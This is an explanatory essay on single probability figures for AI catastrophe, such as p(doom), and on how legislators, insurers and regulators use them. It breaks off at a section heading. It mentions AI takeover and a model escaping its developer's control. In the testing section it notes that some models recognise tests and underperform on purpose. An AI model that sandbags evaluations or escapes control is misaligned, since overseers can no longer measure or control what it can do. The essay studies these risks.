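# Single probability figures for AI risk: who asks for them, who supplies them and what they do to decisions

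## What a single risk figure says and what it leaves out

A single risk figure gives one probability for a harmful outcome, with no range or other indication of how uncertain it is. Most of the probabilities that insurers, engineers and weather forecasters use rest on a long record of past cases. Artificial intelligence has a short record, and none for the worst outcomes, but legislators, regulators, companies and insurers often still want a single figure.

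The best-known figure of this kind is p(doom), a person's own probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term used to be insiders' shorthand. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported a rise in questions about p(doom) after the warning. *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), a column by the economist Tim Harford, quotes the post and calls the term "suddenly mainstream".

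A milder claim, such as "there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050," can sound complete while leaving out the conditions and definitions behind the figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, gives a similar but more detailed forecast. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert sees a 5% chance that by 2050 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Changing almost any part of that forecast would change the number.

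### What has to be fixed first

The figure depends most on how severe an event the question describes. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller event that a headline could still call an AI catastrophe, one in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of that by 2050 at 62%.

The gaps between studies are just as wide. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from "dangerous capabilities" (AI that can deceive, help design weapons and the like) in the five years to 2030. Earlier forecasting tournaments had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01%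 and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues point out that the figures are hard to compare because "catastrophic" started at 1 million deaths in their study and at 800 million in a tournament. Their study also counted any loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, a threshold that fraud alone might reach. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a one-in-four chance that the yearly total reaches $93 billion or more by 2031 if AI progresses rapidly.

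The event being estimated also varies, and it need not involve mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term future for good, possibly while people go on living in comfort. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, warns of an "AI takeover", in which AI systems are in charge on Earth and no human can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would also count a takeover without deaths, which a definition based only on deaths would exclude. Philosophers have not settled the vocabulary either. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential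 catastrophe*, discusses four broad approaches to defining that term.

A risk figure also depends on which catastrophes a person attributes to AI. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI routes as large risks in their own right. Two such people can agree on how likely a terrible war is and still give different figures for "AI catastrophe".

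The deadline attached to a risk figure can change when the figure is repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an essay critical of p(doom), quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". That shortens the period from ten years to a little over four and raises the implied yearly risk from about 1% to about 2.4%.

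Other figures never had a deadline. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. Another group of respondents got the same question with "within the next 100 years" added, and their median was also 5%. A further group considered only disasters that come from human inability to control advanced AI, which is a narrower event and so ought to be no more likely. Their median was 10%. The event also shrank in the retelling: Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give the mean of the hundred-year answers, 14.4%, as "extinction risk", without the disempowerment. (A table caption in the original survey paper takes the same shortcut.)

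A risk figure also has to be for a particular group, and readers easily mistake the risk to humanity for their own. If there is a 5% chance that a tenth of all people die, and everyone is equally likely to be among them, one person's chance of dying that way is 0.5%. Christiano makes a claim about personal risk when he tells his audience that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. An insurer needs a figure for its policyholders, and a health ministry needs one for its country. Neither can calculate that from a worldwide figure without knowing where the harm would fall.

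The last assumption is about what governments and companies do in the meantime. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about each risk twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". With mitigations, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the figure for competitive races between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. They deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they concede that different experts may have pictured different policies. Christiano's "coin flip" chance of a takeover assumes a world that builds AI in the fastest and easiest way it can, and he hopes the real probability is much lower. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a version of the extinction question with the one-word condition "unimpeded" added. The audience's median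 answer was in the 40–60% band. Nobody can tell how much of the jump came from that word, because the audience was self-selected and AI had advanced for two more years.

Low figures need the same scrutiny. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents doubted that a disaster would reach the 10% mark because they expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. Their low figures depend partly on such rules being passed, so a legislator who cites them as a reason not to pass any is removing part of their basis.

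### Four quantities that look alike

Even a claim with all these parts in place may be one of several different quantities, and people slide between them.

A p(doom) is a one-time probability of an extreme outcome. Published values run from below 0.01% to above 95%. Grey and Segerie write that these values are hard to compare because many people give no time frame, and because definitions of "doom" and assumptions about AI development and institutions vary.

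Regulators of dangerous industries more often use the chance of a given harm per year or per unit of activity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites two such limits. In aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable". A similar measure is the yearly chance of harm above a set size. If the chance is the same every year until 2050, the 62% figure for a 50-death or $100 billion event is equivalent to a little under 4% a year.

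Expected yearly damage is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. It includes severity, which a bare probability leaves out, so it is closer to the definition of risk in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which combines likelihood and severity. But it doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss from a certain loss of $10 billion every year, since both have an expected damage of $10 billion a year. An insurer could build the certain loss into its prices, whereas the $10 trillion loss would bankrupt it.

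Finally, a risk figure may measure marginal risk, the extra risk that one model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* defines it as the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and warns about shifting baselines. Suppose each new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of some harm, compared with the models already on sale. Each increase looks negligible, but after ten releases the yearly chance has risen by a full percentage point, a total that no single report contains.

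Converting between yearly and multi-year figures takes one formula. If the chance of the event is p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% a year, the chance of getting through 30 years is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, so the 30-year risk is about 26%. Conversely, a 5% chance over the 24 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050 is roughly 0.21% a year. That is about twenty times the UK nuclear limit, though the limit concerns a risk of death and the AI figure concerns the deaths of hundreds of millions of people. The notes to Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart that puts both kinds of number on one axis, rightly describe the comparison as illustrative.

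The formula depends heavily on the assumption that the years are independent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous in a way that brings a 10% risk every year, and a 90% chance that it brings no risk at all. The risk for the first year is 1%, as before. Over 30 years it is just under 10%, rather than the 26% the formula gives, because there is a 90% chance that the risk never existed. Each year without a catastrophe then makes the harmless case more likely. The annual rate can also change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians under rapid progress are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which imply about 0.2% a year until mid-century and about half that afterwards.

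### Frequencies and degrees of belief

So far "a 5% chance" has passed as if everyone meant the same thing by it. There are two common readings.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run. For example, counting failures can show that 5 percent of a certain type of machine fail each year. This reading needs a reference class, a set of past cases that closely resemble the new one. There are no such cases for human extinction by AI, and some people conclude that a probability for it is meaningless. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes about AI risk, records the argument that valid probability estimates require prior occurrences and known mechanisms, and that AI doom has neither.

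On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability measures how strongly a person expects something. Someone who puts an event at 5% would think five cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. This reading works for things that can happen only once, such as a particular election, and it is the only reading on which p(doom) makes sense. Christiano says there is no quantitative model or reference class to turn to, so any number is somebody's subjective opinion. Saeri and colleagues similarly note that their results summarise expert belief and are not calibrated real-world frequencies.

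A probability that expresses a belief can still be checked to some extent. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in twenty of the things a person calls 5% likely should occur. Harford describes what the psychologist Philip Tetlock asks of a forecast that others can check, which is an objective measure and a deadline, after which one waits. Waiting is little use if the forecast is that everyone will die. So a project with which Tetlock is involved, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, has AI forecasters predict disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters are observable, and the hope is that results on them reveal something about forecasts of the larger ones. It is unclear how much they reveal, since the skills needed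 to forecast fraud losses may have little to do with judging AI takeovers.

### Chance and ignorance

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses a die to explain the next distinction. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is one in three, going by the faces you have seen. But only one face in six is known to have a star, and as many as four in six could. The same evidence gives 17%, 33% or 67%, depending on how you treat the hidden faces.

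A single probability combines two kinds of uncertainty without showing how much of each there is. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If some faces of a die are hidden, looking at them removes the epistemic uncertainty, but the roll is still unpredictable. CSET argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk is epistemic, and for that reason recommends alternatives to ordinary probability.

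Two people can both say 5% on the basis of very different amounts of evidence. Suppose an underwriter followed 1,000 similar firms for a year and saw 50 of them lose money to AI-assisted fraud. A forecaster, asked about a new kind of AI failure with no comparable cases, settles on 5% because it feels about right. Each then observes one new case in which the harm occurs. A standard way to update is to treat the starting estimate as worth some number of past cases and then add the new one. The underwriter goes from 50 in 1,000 to 51 in 1,001, which is still about 5%. If the forecaster's hunch is worth one case, the forecaster goes from 0.05 in 1 to 1.05 in 2, or 52.5%.

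The difference matters for most decisions about AI. A regulator can wait, pay for tests, or write a rule that is easy to reverse, and the value of each option depends on how much the 5% might change. The difference would not matter if both had to place one bet today with no chance to learn more, because the same 5% would justify the same stake. That is probably the best argument that the bare number is enough.

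A risk figure goes beyond its evidence when very different figures would fit that evidence about as well and the statement doesn't make this clear. The forecaster's 5% does this, since 0.5% or 20% might have felt about right on another day. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, think all p(doom) estimates have this defect. They write that probabilities have no authority by themselves, but people are used to numbers that come from a grounded method and trust guesses in the same way. They object to extinction-scale figures, which no validated model produces, but they favour quantitative forecasting in general and do not accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead.

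A range can also go beyond the evidence. The 21.5% in the Delphi study comes with an interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes how far the panel's average might shift with a different draw of experts, and all of them could be wrong together, yet it looks like a range for how dangerous AI might be. An official who declines to name a probability but plans as though the risk were zero also goes beyond the evidence, because zero is a number too and has no better support than 5%.

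A single risk figure can gain unwarranted certainty at any stage. A client may refuse to accept anything except one number, or a supplier may know that the number is a guess and not say so. The caveat can also be lost later, when other people repeat the figure. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", and added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". People probably repeat the 10% more often than the caveat. It therefore helps to know why someone asked for a figure, who supplied it and from what, and how it affects the decision that rests on it.

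## Who asks for one number, and what they want it for

Legislators ask for a single risk figure at hearings, where they want a percentage on the spot, far more often than they write one into law. Statutes usually require an "assessment" or an "estimate" and leave its form open. People responding to a statute can easily give one number where the law would accept or require a fuller answer, so it helps to check the wording first.

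### What the laws require

The closest thing to a legal demand for a number is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. Its reporting duty, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. Each report must include "expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk in the next 30 years" and estimate the likelihood of the events separately from their consequences. "Existential" here means human extinction, while "global catastrophic" covers anything that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

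The rest of the list is less numerical. Congress also required analyses of the most worrying individual threats, a comprehensive list of threats however unlikely, and explanations that a lay reader can follow. It wanted a forecast of whether and why the risk will rise or fall over ten years, proposals for assessing the risk better, and recommendations for new laws. The Secretary must also explain what limits the department's ability to assess the risk, and may add anything else that seems appropriate. AI falls under "emerging technologies", listed next to pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and is not mentioned by name.

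For individual threats, the Secretary has to give separate estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible", and must describe the uncertainties. Oddly, neither provision applies to the 30-year total, although a total can't be more credible than its parts. Suppose the experts put the 30-year chance of catastrophe at 5% for pandemics, 4% for nuclear war and 1% for AI. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99), or about 9.7%. If the department decides that nobody has a credible figure for AI and leaves it out, the total falls to 8.8%, and the department has counted the AI risk as zero without saying so.

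However, the Act requires "estimates", not one figure for AI, so a range or a table of differing expert estimates would be enough. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), also had a 30-year horizon for the trend forecast, which Congress cut to ten years while keeping the 30-year total. The research organisation RAND wrote the first assessment, and Homeland Security published it in autumn 2024, about ten months late, going by the date in The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024).

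The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which seems to require multiplying two numbers. But in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), Gasiola, Cen and Zufall point out that the Commission has never presented a method for the calculation, either in its original impact assessment or in its later guidelines.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, provides the detail for the most advanced models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they wrote it for perhaps 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft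 and OpenAI among them. The Commission gained its powers to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A signatory promises to "estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The estimate can be a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution", or any other adequate format, and it may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The text gives three examples. The first is a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", the second pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and the third gives ranges, X–Y% for the probability and X–Y euros for the damage. A percentage is therefore optional, and it would not be enough on its own because it leaves out severity. A company can meet the requirement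 by writing "moderate" if it can justify that estimate.

That may change without anyone amending the Code. Signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art", and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art is. If quantitative modelling becomes standard practice, a one-word answer will be harder to defend.

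The decision that follows the estimate doesn't need a probability either. Signatories sort their models into risk tiers by capability, and may also use risk estimates. They go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable with a safety margin for possible errors. They must also tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their justification would stop holding, which a single figure can't convey. For signatories' forecasts of when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far, the drafters suggest time ranges or probability distributions, with the assumptions stated.

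California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a minimum size for a catastrophic harm but no probability at which the risk of it becomes material. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

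Large developers must publish how they set their capability thresholds, summarise the results of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They can do all of this in words, and they have a legal reason to prefer words, since the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, but a figure such as "0.5%" is still easier to attack in court than a word such as "low".

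### Questions to witnesses

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, convened a forum on the long-term risks of AI. His prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and asked for specific policy solutions. But according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), he began by asking everyone present for their p(doom). The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. One participant called the exercise "kind of surreal". Schumer later confirmed that the topic had come up, but declined to give his own figure.

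It is hard to see which bill would have depended on the answers. Schumer did learn from the forum that some of the people he had expected to be alarmed were less alarmed than he thought. He could have learned that from a show of hands too, and asking for percentages is a quick way to get the same information.

Legislators also get figures that they never requested. Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" is the clearest case. In the days after it, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction risk*, Senator Mark Kelly wrote that Washington needed to "wake up", Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, and President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who was already working on a bill, wanted companies to test their models with government experts. The number served as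 an alarm, since none of these positions would have been different at 3% or 30%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would a 10% chance of a plane crashing.

On 5 October 2026, Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, asked executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI how each would "quantify the risk" in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, answered "I don't know", as Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk, and called the answers "troubling at best", according to Ya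 Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, contrasts the executives' answers with testimony from former insiders, including Jacob Coxon, who put the chance of losing control above one half.

Dwyer's answer is partly right, because there is no point in arguing over whether the risk is 1% or 20% if both lead to the same decision. But OpenAI does train models, so it must believe that the risk from them is below the levels Dwyer rejected. The fuller quotation in The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* gives Dwyer's standard, that nobody should train a model without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. This is a yes-or-no test, but somebody still has to decide how strong the case must be, and one that leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe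 fails on Dwyer's own terms. The company therefore has to distinguish 1% from something like 0.01%, which takes far more evidence than distinguishing 1% from 20%.

### Company leaders and insurers

Boards seldom publish what they ask of their staff, so the best evidence of what company leaders use is their published safety frameworks, which mostly contain no probabilities. OpenAI's framework tracks a dangerous capability if there is a "plausible threat model" that ends in severe harm, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) interprets "plausible" to mean any probability above zero. The evaluation found minimal detail on how OpenAI judges probability or severity, and recommended explicit estimates of both for each route to harm.

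Insurers need a number because they have to set a premium. The simplest premium is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size, plus a margin. For a policy that pays out $10 million, a 1% yearly chance of a claim means $100,000 a year before the margin. If the evidence would fit anything from 0.2% to 5%, the same calculation gives anything from $20,000 to $500,000. The insurer can charge near the top of that range, cap the payout or decline to cover the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI.

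Insurers need more than a good probability for each customer. Suppose an insurer sells that $10 million policy to 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays out on about ten policies a year, or $100 million, with modest variation. If all 1,000 companies run the same AI model and one fault can hit them all at once, the average yearly cost is still $100 million, but it now comes from one $10 billion year in every 100, with no claims in the other 99. EU rules require an insurer to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200, so it would have to plan for that $10 billion. It therefore needs to know how likely the losses are to happen together, which a single risk figure for each customer doesn't show. P(doom) doesn't help either, because human extinction would not lead to insurance claims.

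### Limits, rankings and budgets

Five reasons for wanting a probability come up repeatedly, and all of them have something to be said for them.

A limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a product exceeds it. Most limits on AI today concern ability, such as whether a model can give "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues object that such a phrase identifies the right worry but is too vague to enforce consistently. Ability alone also doesn't determine harm. Two models may have the same knowledge of pathogens, but one may be behind identity checks and monitoring while the other is free for anyone to download and modify. A test of what the models know would rate them equally dangerous. An estimate of risk can distinguish them because it has to account for who can use each model, how many of those people would try to cause harm and what would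 stop them. It can also show whether a new safeguard has reduced the risk enough.

A government with one budget for pandemics, cyberattacks and AI needs a common unit to rank them, because a risk the health ministry rates "high" may be a hundred times more likely than one the cyber agency rates "high". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds its estimates from how often someone starts an attack, how likely the attack is to succeed and how much harm it does. It claims that policymakers can then compare AI risks with one another and with better-studied risks in other sectors. But two different point estimates always produce a ranking, even when the evidence doesn't support one. If the evidence allows 0.5% to 10% for AI and 2% to 4% for pandemics, nobody knows which is larger, yet "AI 3%, pandemics 2.5%" ranks AI first.

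The case for a number is strongest when money is involved. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and would make a $100 billion disaster less likely. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. A rating such as "moderate" can't be used in that calculation. Whoever decides whether to fund the safeguard is assuming that the reduction is above or below that threshold, and writing the number down at least lets other people see the assumption.

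The economist Charles Manski has studied what happens when a client insists on exact figures. He calls the result "incredible certitude", meaning precise predictions that rest on assumptions too poorly supported to make them credible. His leading example, in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), is the score, a single figure that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) sends the US Congress to predict a bill's effect on the federal deficit, usually over ten years. In March 2010 the CBO told the House that the health-care reform then under debate would reduce deficits by $138 billion over 2010–2019. This required predicting how millions of employers, insurers and patients would respond to untried rules, but the CBO's letter gave no range. Manski classes this as "conventional certitude", meaning that people accept the figure by custom, whether or not it is accurate. He also repeats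 a story that President Lyndon Johnson told an economist that ranges were for cattle and that he wanted a number.

Congress wants a single figure because its budget rules allow members to block a bill that would raise the deficit too far, and whoever rules on the objection needs to know whether the bill exceeds the limit. Having one neutral office supply the figure also stops each party from bringing its own. Manski respects the CBO's reputation for impartiality, but he wants it to report intervals. A legislator who sees only the $138 billion estimate can't tell how likely the bill is to cost money instead of saving it, and has no reason to pay for research that might narrow the range.

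An AI risk figure would share the faults of a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) score without the consistency that makes those scores tolerable. The CBO applies the same conventions to every bill, so even badly wrong scores can help Congress compare two bills if both are wrong in the same direction. The figures for AI come from many people, who use different definitions and deadlines.

### Being open to audit, and having a defence

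One advantage of a numerical estimate is that it can be shown to be wrong. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a serious incident at 2% for each of its 50 products. An auditor should then expect about one incident a year. If there are five in the first year, the auditor can calculate that luck alone would produce that many about once in 300 years, and can ask for an explanation. The auditor could not do this if the company had only called the risk "low". An audit can also start before anything goes wrong. Jackson and colleagues think it is worth setting out the chain of events that leads to harm even before anyone puts numbers on it, because this exposes assumptions and missing evidence.

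The check works only if the company can't choose its own method, and Gasiola and colleagues show how much that choice can change the result. If a chatbot seriously harms a user in one conversation out of ten million, the risk per conversation is negligible. But if people have a billion conversations with it each year, it harms about 100 of them, and the chance of a year without harm is practically nil. Both descriptions are accurate. A company might also give probability zero to anything that has not yet happened in its own data, which rewards it for collecting as little data as possible. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". They worry about it because the AI Act lets companies assess their own systems, and a low enough risk can get a system out of the high-risk category and its obligations. They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations instead of a single number.

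The remaining reason is that officials have to defend their decisions to people who would have decided otherwise. Theodore Porter, a historian of science, built his account of quantification in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) around this. Experts with good judgement often give up some of it in favour of rules of calculation, and he argues that they do so when outsiders with power over them don't trust them.

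His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law allowed the federal government to pay for flood control only if the benefits exceeded the costs, and for a while Congress accepted the Corps' own rather flexible estimates. Then railways and power companies that stood to lose business from the projects attacked the Corps' figures, as did the Bureau of Reclamation and the Department of Agriculture, which had their own projects and their own ways of counting. The Corps could not win these fights by asking people to trust its engineers, so it moved towards stricter and more uniform rules, and in 1950 a committee of the rival agencies proposed a common set. Experts in a stronger position resisted such rules. French state engineers, an elite with a secure place in government, also calculated costs and benefits but kept more room for discretion. In 1853 British actuaries told a parliamentary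 committee that no published formula could replace an actuary's judgement about whether a life insurance company was sound.

Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Officials can hide behind it out of cowardice, but it also protects people. An official who follows a numerical rule has to treat two applicants with the same figure alike, and a rejected applicant has something specific to dispute.

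His account fits the New York hearing well. The council members could not examine the models, had little reason to take the companies' word, and asked for a number. Dwyer, speaking for people who can examine the models, offered OpenAI's "commitment to safety" instead, much as the actuaries had offered their judgement. The account should also worry anyone who supplies such a number. If distrust drives the demand, people will ask for numbers most when a technology is new and contested, which is also when there is least evidence to support them.

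### Which requests need a probability

Many decisions need only a yes or a no. Under SB 53, a developer has to judge whether a risk is foreseeable and material. The EU's AI Act bans some practices, including, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act considers severity first, because simply multiplying probability by severity would make a terrible but very unlikely harm look mild. The New York council's bills would require companies to disclose information about their AI tools, have outsiders approve systems before use in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of fines. Whether each of these is a good idea does not depend on whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Menin might have learned more by asking each company questions an executive can answer under oath, such as which of its models could help someone kill 50 people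 and what would stop that person.

A ranking is enough for other decisions. A safety team with money to test for only two of ten dangers needs to know which two are worst. If Schumer had asked the forum to rank the dangers and say what evidence would change the ranking, he would have learned more about where to legislate than from twenty values of p(doom).

A range can be enough to settle a decision. If the limit is one in 10,000 a year and the estimate is between one in 1,000 and one in 10, the uncertainty is a factor of 100, but the whole range is over the limit. Likewise, the government should buy the $200 million safeguard if analysts think it would cut the yearly chance of disaster by between 1 and 5 percentage points, and should not if they think the cut would be between 0.001 and 0.05 points.

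The decision is hard when the range includes the break-even value of 0.2, such as a range of 0.05 to 1 point. A single estimate of 0.3 would settle it, but would hide the fact that the evidence is consistent with values on both sides of 0.2. The official needs to know how likely the different values are, and what it would cost to find out more before committing the money. If the money has to go out this week, the official also needs a best estimate.

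Only people who will use the answer in further calculations need a probability. An insurer has to set a premium, and an analyst who follows the 2022 Act strictly has to combine the risks from pandemics, war and emerging technologies into a 30-year total. One number each is inadequate even for them, because the insurer also has to know how bad the worst year in 200 could be, and the analyst has to know which of the numbers in the total are guesses.

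## Judging how far the evidence supports a number

Most AI risk figures rest on tests of a model, an argument about how a disaster would happen, or forecasters' judgement, and each of these gives only limited support for a number.

### What a clean test result can show

A developer who runs 1,000 tests on a model and sees no failures can't conclude that the failure rate is zero, because a rare failure may not have come up yet. As with years without a catastrophe, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate is p and the tests are independent. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the developer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million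 clean tests.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Keyhole surgery was spreading fast, and some surgeons were reporting that none of their patients had died. After 100 operations without a death, the death rate could still be as high as 3%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did the same calculation for AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. A model that gives no harmful answers on AdvBench could still have a harm rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, and one that does so once in 10,000 would have a 95% chance.

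Kaur thinks critics who call benchmarks useless go too far. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful response, and seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined are at least that long. But the suites are too short to give the same assurance about rare harms. For a harm rate of one in 100,000, that would take about 300,000 prompts, and the longest suite has 2,100.

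People also misuse the rule by treating the upper limit as an estimate. A model that never fails would also pass a thousand tests. Drug-safety staff use 3/n when they have to assign a frequency to a side effect that nobody saw in the trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. Similarly, if a company tests one product 100 times and another 10,000 times and neither fails, the upper limits are 3% and 0.03%. If a manager puts those limits into a cost-benefit calculation, the first product looks 100 times as dangerous and gets the money for safeguards, even though the only known difference is that it was tested less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution may backfire, and recommends using all the available information instead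 of a deliberately pessimistic limit.

### Why tests of AI models are rarely representative

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Tests of AI models usually meet neither condition.

Benchmark prompts tend to come in families of variations on one template, and a model that refuses one member will probably refuse the rest. If each family has 25 members and the answers within it are even slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), Kaur's correction makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 150 independent ones. As a rough guide, that raises the upper limit from 0.57% to about 2%.

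The prompts also differ from what people type. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Unless someone can say how the two sets are related, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use, since every failure could come from the kind of request the test left out. Kaur cautions that the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, and that a benchmark full of attacks might look much more like real attackers' traffic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of that traffic, so nobody outside the companies can check.

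Unlike aircraft parts, some AI models can recognise when they are being tested and do worse on purpose, so a developer's tests may find no dangerous ability even in a model that has one.

Testers can also miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, built a method for setting an upper limit on the chance that the next session will bring a new kind of failure. The developer updates the limit after every session and stops testing once it is low enough. Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. The limit took 3,045 sessions on average to fall below 10%. By the rule of three, 30 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure would be enough for that limit, but new kinds kept appearing.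 The method works only if the test sessions have the same mix of tasks as real use or differ from it in a way the developer knows.

### What aviation software taught

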